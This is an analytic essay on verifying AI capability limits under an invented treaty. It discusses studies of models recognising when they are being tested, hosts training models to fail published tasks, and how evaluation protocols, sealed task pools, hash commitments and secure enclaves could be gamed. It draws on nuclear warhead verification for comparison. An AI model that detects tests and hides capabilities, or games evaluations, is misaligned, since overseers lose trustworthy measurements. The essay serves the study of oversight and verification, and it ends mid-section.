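In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

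The questions that worked best differed between models, and using one fixed set for all of them lowered the measured ability to recognise a test by up to 0.08. A fixed set of prompts can therefore cause under-elicitation. The study measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model that recognises a test may still do its best.

Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11 per cent for Opus 4.5.

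*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often said it suspected a test that the tests were unreliable. The paper also found that simple detectors could tell tests from real use in the internal signals of all six models it examined. Using these detectors requires access to a model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American think tank IAPS, says that outside evaluators, including the US government's centre, lack the time and access to investigate the problem rigorously.

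### Allied testers and the same test

If a frozen protocol is to settle disputes, two competent teams that follow it should get the same score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found out how difficult this is in its first joint exercise. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran public benchmarks on one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these percentages:

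| Team | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On mathematics, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the teams traced the gap to the limits on reply length and the software that extracted the final answer from each reply.

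A difference of 6.5 points could raise a model's score from 57 to above the invented treaty's trigger of 60. These teams were allies testing a model that anyone could download, and they met every week. Rivals might well refuse to share code and logs, and then neither could show that a bug had caused the difference.

The reading scores differ because the teams varied their prompts on purpose. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points more than the British team, which used basic instructions. A frozen protocol would remove this variation, but one that used the British prompt would also miss the extra 9.4 points.

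A second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third covered AI agents. Among other changes since the second, its organisers used two AI models instead of one to mark the answers, and kept those marks off the human markers' main sheet to avoid influencing them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and AI markers still disagreed on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language and the AI marker. A fixed protocol therefore has to specify who marks the answers as well as how.

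For the hacking part of the third exercise, British, European Union and Australian testers ran two open-weight models on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Both models started with 10 attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a fixed level of randomness in their replies. The testers then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt made no significant difference. More randomness worsened one model's results but hardly affected the other's, although the report is inconsistent about which model did worse.

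Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million also made almost no difference. A treaty written on that evidence might have fixed the budget at 2.5 million, too little for the AISI hacking tasks that take 10 million or more. Seah and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to more capable models. A fixed protocol would therefore need an expiry date, and the governments would have to negotiate its replacement, each knowing which version suited its own models.

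The exercise also uncovered mistakes that would have remained if the test had been fixed in advance. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another task failed every time for both models, apparently because the test machine couldn't download a file. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Some of those attempts could still have succeeded, but the faults may have made the scores too low.

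The tasks were also easy to recognise as tests. In one of the two sets, the prompt tells the model to find a string that starts with "picoCTF", the name of a hacking contest for students.

After the exercise, Seah and colleagues recommended a quick trial on a few tasks before the full test to find each model's best settings. The network, since renamed, went further in its first official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It advises testers to mark every model's answers in the same way, but to standardise prompts and settings only as far as the test's purpose requires. If they want to know the most a model can do, they should adapt the prompts to it and record what they changed, why, and how this affected the result. The guidance leaves out red-teaming and refers readers elsewhere for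 tests of agents, so it doesn't cover the tests that a treaty on hacking would need most. The members planned to cover tests of agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The trouble with adapting

An adaptive team can repair a broken task or raise a token limit during the test, but each change would reveal some know-how to the host's observers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) advises the two institutes to withhold some categories of information even from allies in the rest of the network.

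Results are also harder to compare when every test takes a different course. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that moving from testing a single model to testing a whole system, and then several agents, adds many more sources of variation. If the testers also choose new methods as they go, two governments may never agree on why their scores differ.

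The host may also suspect that the testers are collecting intelligence. A team might start by testing ordinary network intrusion and then turn to one brand of power-grid controller because the model had shown promise there, or because the team's own government wanted to know about that controller. The host would see the same prompts in either case. If the protocol had been fixed in advance, the host could have objected to those prompts months earlier.

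Comparability matters less for proving a breach, because one score above the trigger within the agreed budget is enough. The testers could adapt freely while searching for a method, then freeze the one that worked and rerun it for the official score.

### A fixed floor and a short adaptive round

In the simplest mixed design, both models first take the same fixed test. The testers then get a limited adaptive round, perhaps ten working days with a set amount of computing power and a list of permitted methods. Either round can establish a breach. Suppose the hypothetical model scores 48 on the fixed test and 66 after the adaptive round.

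The host already knows the whole frozen test, so it learns nothing from it. In the adaptive round, it sees the prompts and training examples that pass through its machines, but only for ten days. The testers get a score they can compare with other models' scores and a better estimate of the worst case. They can't tell from the 18-point difference alone whether the host had prepared its model for the frozen test or the extra work had brought out more ability.

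The host could contest the score of 66 by arguing that the testers exceeded their budget, which complete logs would settle, that they taught the model the skill, or that they got lucky. Suppose the testers try 20 methods on 100 tasks, and the model's true score with each method is 55. Chance moves each result by about 5 points either way, so the best of the 20 will score about 64 on average if the errors are independent. A model that complies with the treaty would then appear to break it.

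The remedy is to choose the method on one set of tasks and take the official score from another. Li and colleagues did this by choosing their questions for each model using a fifth of the transcripts and checking them on the rest. The treaty would then need a supply of tasks new to both the model and the adaptive team.

### Tasks from a sealed pool

The testers could prepare a pool of, say, 2,000 tasks, keep it secret and draw 200 at random on the day of the test. The treaty's public text would include a few examples and a description of the pool, so the host would know the subjects but not the questions. The US government already runs a milder version. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation*, which began in July 2026, tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis in fields such as genomics.

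If the test ran on the host's machines, the host would see the 200 tasks it was given but not the other 1,800. The testers would have to retire those 200, so the pool would last for ten tests at most. It might not last that long, because the host could write tasks similar to those it had seen and train its next model to fail them.

A partial leak would do less damage. If the model's true score is 70 and it fails every task the host knows about, the host would need to know more than one task in seven, or about 290 of the 2,000, to push the expected score below 60. The testers could look for such preparation by reversing the Canadian institute's check for contamination. Suppose the model scores 55 on 200 published tasks and 70 on 200 sealed ones of equal difficulty. Luck would produce a gap that large in fewer than one test in 500, so the testers would have good reason to suspect that the host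 had trained the model to fail the published tasks.

Drawing tasks at random gives the testers a score with a known margin of error. A score of 70 per cent on 200 tasks has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 76 per cent, which is entirely above the trigger. A score of 64 per cent has an interval of 57 to 70 per cent, and the host could reasonably demand another draw before accepting a breach. The host could also complain that the pool contained easy or faulty tasks, and the mistakes in the network's exercise show that this complaint might be justified. Someone both sides accept would have to inspect the pool, which would create another way for the secrets to leak.

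### Committing to methods by hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string or make a different file that gives the same string. Testers can therefore publish the string before a test and reveal the file only if there is a dispute. Anyone can then hash the file to check that it hasn't changed.

If a file is short enough to guess, such as the answer to a question with four options, the host could hash every possibility and compare the results with the testers' hash. The testers would prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

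Marking schemes are good candidates for this treatment because some contain classified information and the host's machines never need to hold them. The model's replies would go to the testers, who would mark them in their own country. Normally the host would have to trust a rival's marks, but if the testers published a hash of each task's marking rule before the test, they couldn't change the rule after seeing the replies.

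Suppose that the model passes 140 of 200 tasks and scores 70. To bring the score below 60, the host would have to overturn 21 of those passes. The testers could defend the result by revealing the marking rules for 18 of the 140 passes, chosen at random. If at least 21 of the 140 passes were wrong, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance that all 18 were sound. Finding all 18 sound would therefore be strong evidence for the breach, and the other 122 rules would stay secret.

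Hashes would also stop either side from rigging the random draw. Each government would choose a secret number and publish its hash, then both would reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the tasks. Neither could choose its number in response to the other's. The government that revealed second could still calculate the sum first and refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the treaty would have to treat a refusal as a failed test.

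A hash does much less to protect training examples, because the host receives them anyway if it runs the fine-tuning service. Hiding them from the host during the test would require special hardware such as a secure enclave. The hash would still prove which examples the testers had planned to use, but not that the examples were fair. The treaty would also have to limit each test to one published hash per file. Otherwise, the testers could commit to 20 versions and reveal the one that gave the result they wanted.

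To win a dispute, the testers would have to reveal a secret. A host could contest every finding just to learn the marking rules, so the treaty might limit the number of challenges or have a small panel from third countries examine the files in private. If neither safeguard seemed reliable, testers might leave a breach unreported to protect the classified method that uncovered it.

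## What can nuclear warhead verification teach?

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on how to check an object without learning its owner's secrets. Past agreements between the United States and Russia mostly avoided this problem by limiting deployed long-range weapons, which inspectors can track by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. Warheads in storage or waiting to be taken apart are much harder to check.

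A state that promises to dismantle 100 warheads could deliver 100 sealed containers, fill some of them with scrap, and keep the real warheads. Inspectors would like to look inside, but a warhead's design is one of the state's most sensitive secrets, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries build the bomb. Even a measurement from outside can reveal too much, because plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays that pass through the container, and a detailed record of them shows the amount and type of plutonium inside.

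### A detector in a sealed box

An information barrier lets the equipment take a full measurement but shows the inspectors only the result the parties agreed to share. American and Russian specialists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, to design one called the AVNG. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes its parts.

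Two detectors measure the container. One counts neutrons, and the other measures the energies of gamma rays, which differ between isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons). Simple computers combine the readings to calculate the mass of plutonium. The computers sit in a cabinet that blocks stray signals, and they have no hard drives. Their software is on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the secret data exist only in memory that is erased when the power is cut.

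The computers compare the results with agreed limits, and a panel outside shows only whether the object passed. The operator can only press a few switches, and each connection through the barrier carries data in only one direction. A separate device, the security watchdog, cuts the power if anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement.

The AVNG also has an open mode, in which inspectors measure an unclassified sample and see all the data on a monitor. This is useful only if the device works the same way in both modes. In the version that Russian engineers later built, one computer receives the signal that a container is secret and blocks the monitor. According to *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, a second computer makes the measurement and never receives that signal. The second computer therefore lacks the kind of cue that Volkswagen's software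 used to recognise an emissions test.

### Attributes and templates

An attribute test checks whether an object has certain agreed properties. The AVNG checks that the container holds plutonium, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons plutonium, and that the mass is above an agreed minimum. None of these limits has to be secret. But *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) points out that a host that knows the limits also knows exactly how far it can cheat. If the minimum is 2 kilograms and each real component contains 3 (an invented figure), the host could hand over 2.1 kilograms each time and keep 90 kilograms over 100 containers.

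A template test compares the object's whole radiation pattern with that of a warhead known to be genuine. It could detect the missing 0.9 kilograms and can tell one type of warhead from another. But somebody has to supply the first genuine warhead, which Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) calls a "golden warhead". Inspectors could choose one from a missile in active service, where a state would be unlikely to keep a fake. The template is also a detailed record of a secret design, so both sides would have to agree on how to protect it.

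### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to create a system for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The participants considered four levels of ambition, from accepting only unclassified material to monitoring the removal of warheads from missiles. They chose the second level, at which the IAEA would confirm that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead. This allowed them to check attributes without needing a template.

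The participants also needed a rough idea of how much cheating would matter. They used 1 per cent of the monitored stock, reasoning that losing control of that much could signal a strategic change. In a store of 1,000 containers, that would be ten fakes. If measuring a fake always exposed it, inspectors would need to measure about 260 randomly chosen containers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

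American specialists built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. At the second demonstration, Russian visitors chose which sample the Americans should measure again, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. Langner and colleagues report that both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data, and that the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested letting the host read error codes in private, through a link that the host could not use to interfere with the measurement.

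By November 2001, Washington and Moscow were close to a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and the project ended the next year. The final report said the working group had found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA inspections. But according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea later named the authentication of instruments as an unresolved issue. Authentication means satisfying the inspectors that a device works as designed, and without it they have little reason to trust what its lights show.

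Work on the AVNG continued after the initiative ended. Russia's VNIIEF laboratory built one under a contract with the American laboratories and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009. The device was in a secure area, so the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed events by telephone, and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an object the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording.

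In *AVNG System Demonstration*, Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report that every measurement produced the correct pattern of lights. A source with 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium passed all three tests. On the last day, the operators measured a 1-kilogram source in open mode, then filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified and measured it again in secure mode. When they opened a door during a secret measurement, the system shut itself down.

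The demonstration was easier than a real inspection. The samples had certified contents, the two sides had agreed on the programme beforehand, and nobody was trying to pass off a fake. The hardest of the four plutonium sources had 2 kilograms with an isotope ratio of 0.10, exactly on both limits, but Kondratov and colleagues don't describe measuring it. The results therefore give little evidence of how often the device would be wrong in a close case.

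### Britain and Norway

In 2007, Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not legally teach it anything about making them. The engineers therefore started with cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium that both sides could discuss freely, according to the UK Government. They first field-tested two jointly designed prototypes during an exercise in Norway in June 2009.

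Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes later work on the device. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed it to improve its accuracy, and tested the new analysis on standard samples in 2014. The device checks one attribute, the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes. The team wrote its software in both a high-level programming language and assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. The two governments call the device a research tool and say it would be difficult to use in real inspections.

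Britain and Norway learned at least as much from role-play. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, British staff played the host, "Torland", and Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania". The host withheld the building plans and would not explain how its containers were made. The inspectors couldn't work out how material might leave the building unseen, or whether the host could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection plan. Even a perfect detector would not have solved this, because the inspectors didn't know enough about the place where they would use it.

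### Who touches the device last?

According to MacArthur (2000), an information barrier must prevent any release of secrets and give confidence that the display depends on the real measurement. The host certifies the first point and the inspectors authenticate the second. Either task would be fairly simple if the side doing it had sole access to the device. But sole access would let the host make the display always show a pass, or let the inspectors add a hidden recorder. Each side will therefore want to be the last to examine the device, but only one can be.

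Joint design solves part of the problem, because both sides then know what the device should contain. Building several identical copies solves much of the rest. The host examines them all to check that they leak nothing. The inspectors then pick one at random for the inspection and take others home to pull apart. The host can't safely let them take the one they used, because it has handled secret data.

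Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take three home. A host that rigs one copy has a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors use it. Rigging two gives the host its best odds, but there is still only about a 13 per cent chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home three clean ones, and a 53 per cent chance that they take home at least one rigged copy. These odds assume that the inspectors' laboratory would recognise the tampering, which is easier with a simple device. Thron and colleagues emphasise the AVNG's plain, modular construction, but say that authentication builds confidence in layers and generally can't make it absolute.

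### A proof without a secret to protect

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their 2012 conference paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts their marbles to check that she has been honest. She then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.

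If those buckets held 412 marbles each and Bob now counts 419 in both, he knows that the bags held the same number. He can't tell that each contained seven, because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which the three published in *Nature* in 2014, uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the object to a row of detectors, and dense parts of the object block more of the beam. The host secretly preloads each detector with the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block from reaching it. In this invented example, three detectors would each count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way.

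| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count through a genuine warhead | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Preload for a genuine warhead | 700 | 500 | 300 |
| Total the inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Count through a fake | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total for the fake with the same preload | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 |

A genuine warhead gives a flat reading of 1,000, which the inspectors could have predicted without measuring anything, while the fake gives an uneven reading. Counts of this size typically vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) through chance alone, so a difference of 200 is very unlikely to be luck.

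The random variation must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host preloaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 from the beam would vary, and inspectors who saw many readings could work out the 300 from how much the readings fluctuated. The host therefore uses a neutron source to make the preload, so that it varies randomly too. The total then fluctuates as an ordinary count of 1,000 would, whatever the warhead's design.

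A cheating host could still prepare a preload that suits its fake. To guard against this, the inspectors ask for two sets of detectors, one for a warhead they already accept as genuine and one for the object under test, and toss a coin to decide which set goes with which. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, there is a half chance that each set goes with the object it was prepared for and both readings are flat. Otherwise, both are uneven. If the host prepares both sets for a real warhead, the fake always gives an uneven reading.

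The host's best chance of cheating undetected in a single round is therefore 1 in 2. With new preloads and a new coin toss each round, that chance falls to 1 in 32 over five rounds and about 1 in 1,000 over ten. A host that cheats also risks its own secrets, because inspectors can learn something from an uneven reading about how the real warhead differs from the fake.

These odds assume that a mismatch always shows. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for mismatches that pass by chance. If *n* is the number of objects, including the genuine one, and *β* is the chance that a mismatch passes, the host's chance of escaping one round is at most

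1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*).

With two objects and *β* = 0.1, this is 55 per cent after one round and about 5 per cent after five independent rounds. With ten objects, it is 19 per cent after one round.

### Later experiments

The 2014 paper relied on calculations. Philippe and colleagues ran the first physical test of the method, using blocks of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so the host can preload the tubes with them. The tubes contain no electronics for either side to tamper with.

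Seven tubes stood behind the blocks, and each should have ended with about 1,200 bubbles if the object was genuine. The arrangement that matched the reference gave even counts across the tubes, within the expected noise. The researchers also tested four fakes. Three were unmistakable: one had the blocks reversed, one had a steel block added and one had a steel block removed. The fourth had one steel block replaced with aluminium, and chance alone would produce counts that uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

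The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, and nobody tried to cheat. A more sophisticated fake might have the right shape but the wrong isotopes, such as plutonium from a power reactor. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) addresses this with gamma rays, which particular isotopes absorb and re-emit at characteristic energies. The design in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* examines shape and isotopes together and scrambles the result physically, without electronics or software.

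### Where the comparison with AI fails

A warhead emits the same radiation no matter who measures it, but a model's score depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities. If the test inside a sealed device got a score of only 40 from the invented model, which can reach 70, the device would show a green light even though the model breaks the treaty. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. They might show that the host ran a certain test on certain weights and got a score below 60, but not that a better test would also have given a score below 60.

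The two hosts also want opposite results. A state dismantling warheads wants inspectors to find plutonium, and it can't produce the signal without something very like plutonium in the container. The host of an AI test wants testers to find nothing, and that result is easier to fake. A closer nuclear comparison is a state that hides plutonium behind heavy shielding, although inspectors can at least look for the shielding because it is a physical object.

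Templates don't help much with capability either. Two models can be equally good at breaking into networks without sharing a single weight, so there is no "golden model" to compare others with. A template can show that two copies are the same model, and this is easier with AI than with warheads, because identical files match exactly while two warheads of the same design differ slightly in manufacture. But even a trivial change to the weights breaks the match.

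The nuclear inspectors' methods were mostly public. The AVNG's detectors resemble equipment the IAEA already used in ordinary inspections, so the barrier had to protect only the inspected object. In an AI test, the barrier would also have to protect the testers' methods. The secure enclave, the computing counterpart of the AVNG's sealed cabinet, is an attempt to protect both.

A sealed test also works much better with a frozen protocol than with adaptive red-teaming, because testers who see only a red or green light learn almost nothing about why a run failed. Faults would be hard to trace too, as they were in the American prototypes. Inside a sealed device, a mistake like the wrong file name in the allied testers' exercise would have lowered the score, and the host would have had no reason to complain.

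Designers also cannot easily hide from a model that it is being tested, because it has to read the tasks to attempt them. The AVNG's measuring computer, by contrast, receives no information about whether the object is secret.

Finally, the working figure of 1 per cent has no obvious AI equivalent. Hiding ten warheads out of 1,000 gains a state ten warheads, but a state that hides one dangerous model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. Inspectors who check 99 models out of 100 may therefore miss the only dangerous one.

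### What rival AI testers could still copy

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that a model meets a technical rule, such as scoring below a certain level on a stated test, from deciding whether the rule addresses the danger. Nuclear methods can help with the first task, mainly by showing which model the host tested and whether the host ran the agreed software. The second task requires people who understand elicitation.

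Joint design is probably the part of warhead verification that transfers best to AI testing. American and Chinese engineers could build the testing machine together and begin with a harmless stand-in, as the British and Norwegians did with cobalt-60. Testing translation first, for instance, would let them argue openly about the machine without discussing network attacks. Baker and colleagues also propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would monitor the data passing between AI chips, but they say many of the technologies in their report have yet to be built or properly tested against attack.

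Random selection would work for AI servers much as it does for radiation detectors. The host could provide ten identical servers, and the testing state could choose one for the test and take others home to dismantle. But a modern AI server is far more complicated than the AVNG, so a laboratory would be less likely to find a hidden change. The host would also have to be willing to give its rival the chips in the dismantled servers, which may be a problem for the United States when it restricts exports of its best chips.

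The AVNG's two modes would also be useful for AI testing. In open mode, both sides would run an open-weight model and read every reply. In secure mode, the same machine would test the secret model and show only the result. The machine would also need reference samples, as the AVNG had with its certified plutonium, and models with password-locked skills could fill that role. Some samples should be close to the limit, which the Sarov demonstration seems to have left out.

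Showing only a pass or fail would protect the host's exact score and its results on individual tasks. But the two governments would have to fix the limit and the number of tests in advance. Testers who could change the limit between tests could find any whole-number score from 0 to 100 with seven answers, by halving the range each time.

All this takes years. The Trilateral Initiative held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract, and 13 years passed between its start and the demonstration at Sarov. Plutonium didn't change in that time, but a jointly built machine for testing AI would have to work on models that nobody had designed when the project began.

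## Can a secure enclave hide both the weights and the tests?

A secure enclave is a protected area in some commercial processors that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. A host could load its weights into an enclave, the testers could load their tasks, and each side would see only the agreed result. Google and a few partners did this in 2026 with fixed lists of prompts. No published pilot has included fine-tuning, and chip makers don't design enclaves to withstand a government that has the machine in its own building.

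### What each side needs and what it hides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* describes the problem in set notation. A model owner *m* and an evaluator *e* each have a private set of information, *P*ₘ and *P*ₑ, that they want to keep from the other. Each also has a set *R*ₘ or *R*ₑ of things it needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when both sets of needs run into the other side's secrets:

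*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and ≠ ∅ means the overlap isn't empty. "Information" here includes facts, access to a model, and assurances, such as a guarantee that a result is accurate.

In the invented treaty case, *P*ₘ contains the host's weights and training methods. *R*ₑ contains the ability to fine-tune the model and proof that it is the one the host really uses. *P*ₑ contains the testers' tasks, training examples and marking rules. The host doesn't strictly need to see these, but *R*ₘ includes an assurance that the testers are staying within agreed limits. The obvious way for the host to get that assurance is to watch everything the testers do.

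A secure enclave is meant to reduce what each side needs to see, without changing what each side keeps private. The testers would get a trustworthy result computed from the weights without having access to them. The host would not see the prompts, but would get proof that only approved software had run.

Today most outside evaluators send their prompts to the developer's own service. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but an evaluator cannot check this. The paper also considers the argument that letting the developer watch allows it to help the evaluators do better. Anthropic once wrote that it could have helped the group now called METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the group's methods. A rival state would have much less reason to offer such help sincerely.

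### An enclave test, step by step

The fullest public description of an enclave test comes from Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*. It depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. From these the processor derives a private key for signing statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A test then goes like this:

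1. **Agree on the code.** The two sides settle which programs will run and what will come out. The host can supply a mock model, with the right inputs and outputs but invented contents, so that the testers can write their programs without touching the real one.
2. **Start the enclave.** One side provides or rents the machine. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special rights. The processor creates a fresh key, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key at the end.
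3. **Check the attestation.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The processor signs the list of hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation. Each side compares the hashes with those it expects. It also puts a random number of its own into the request, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
4. **Send in the secrets.** The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just created. The host encrypts its weights, and the testers encrypt their tasks, so that only this enclave can read them.
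5. **Run the test.** The enclave waits until both sides have approved the code.
6. **Release the result.** The enclave sends the agreed output to one or both sides, and then shuts down.

A hash is useful only if both sides know which program it belongs to. The source code should therefore be public, and the build process should produce exactly the same file every time, so that anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Both sides can then read the code to check that it doesn't copy anything out of the enclave.

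However, the host's software for running the model and the testers' scaffold may also contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions are elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The other side doesn't learn which operations the hidden code performs or in what order, but it knows that none of them can send data out of the enclave.

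Large models run mostly on GPUs, the specialised chips that handle AI calculations, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. A whitepaper by Anthropic describes doing this either with a GPU or similar chip that has its own enclave support, or by connecting the chip to an enclave in the main processor. Early enclaves also had too little memory for big models. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, describes this problem as solved by the latest GPUs.

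### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's private data, ran the first trial in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and AISI supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions. They ran the test on one NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

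The whole process, from writing and approving the computation to returning the result, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the answer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a figure of under two hours for the run once the files were in place. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, which didn't matter with GPT-2 but would with a secret model.

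On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trials with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents them mainly as a way to keep test questions out of training data. The trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private. Google calls it "frontier class", but it is a light model from a much earlier series than Gemini 4 Argon, which AISI was testing in October.

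Two institutes supplied prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says neither institute could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

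Trask and colleagues acknowledge three ways this fell short of the full design. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators had to rely on Google for part of the proof that Google couldn't see their prompts. Two organisations on good terms can accept that, but Chinese testers examining an American model could not.

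The pilots' prompts also measured whether the model would produce harmful content, whereas a treaty would need to test the most it could do in skilled hands. The technical report publishes no scores, and its figure of under 5 per cent for the computing overhead comes from an NVIDIA article, not its own measurement. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the model's replies, so whole replies left the enclave. In a treaty test, the rival would get text it could use for distillation, and the host couldn't check that text because it would leave encrypted.

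The US government has shown interest in the same software. On 27 March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement on testing models when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. It lists national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but it names only applications that measure AI's effects on work and productivity. The announcement includes no commitment to a particular test and does not mention fine-tuning.

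### Looking inside the model

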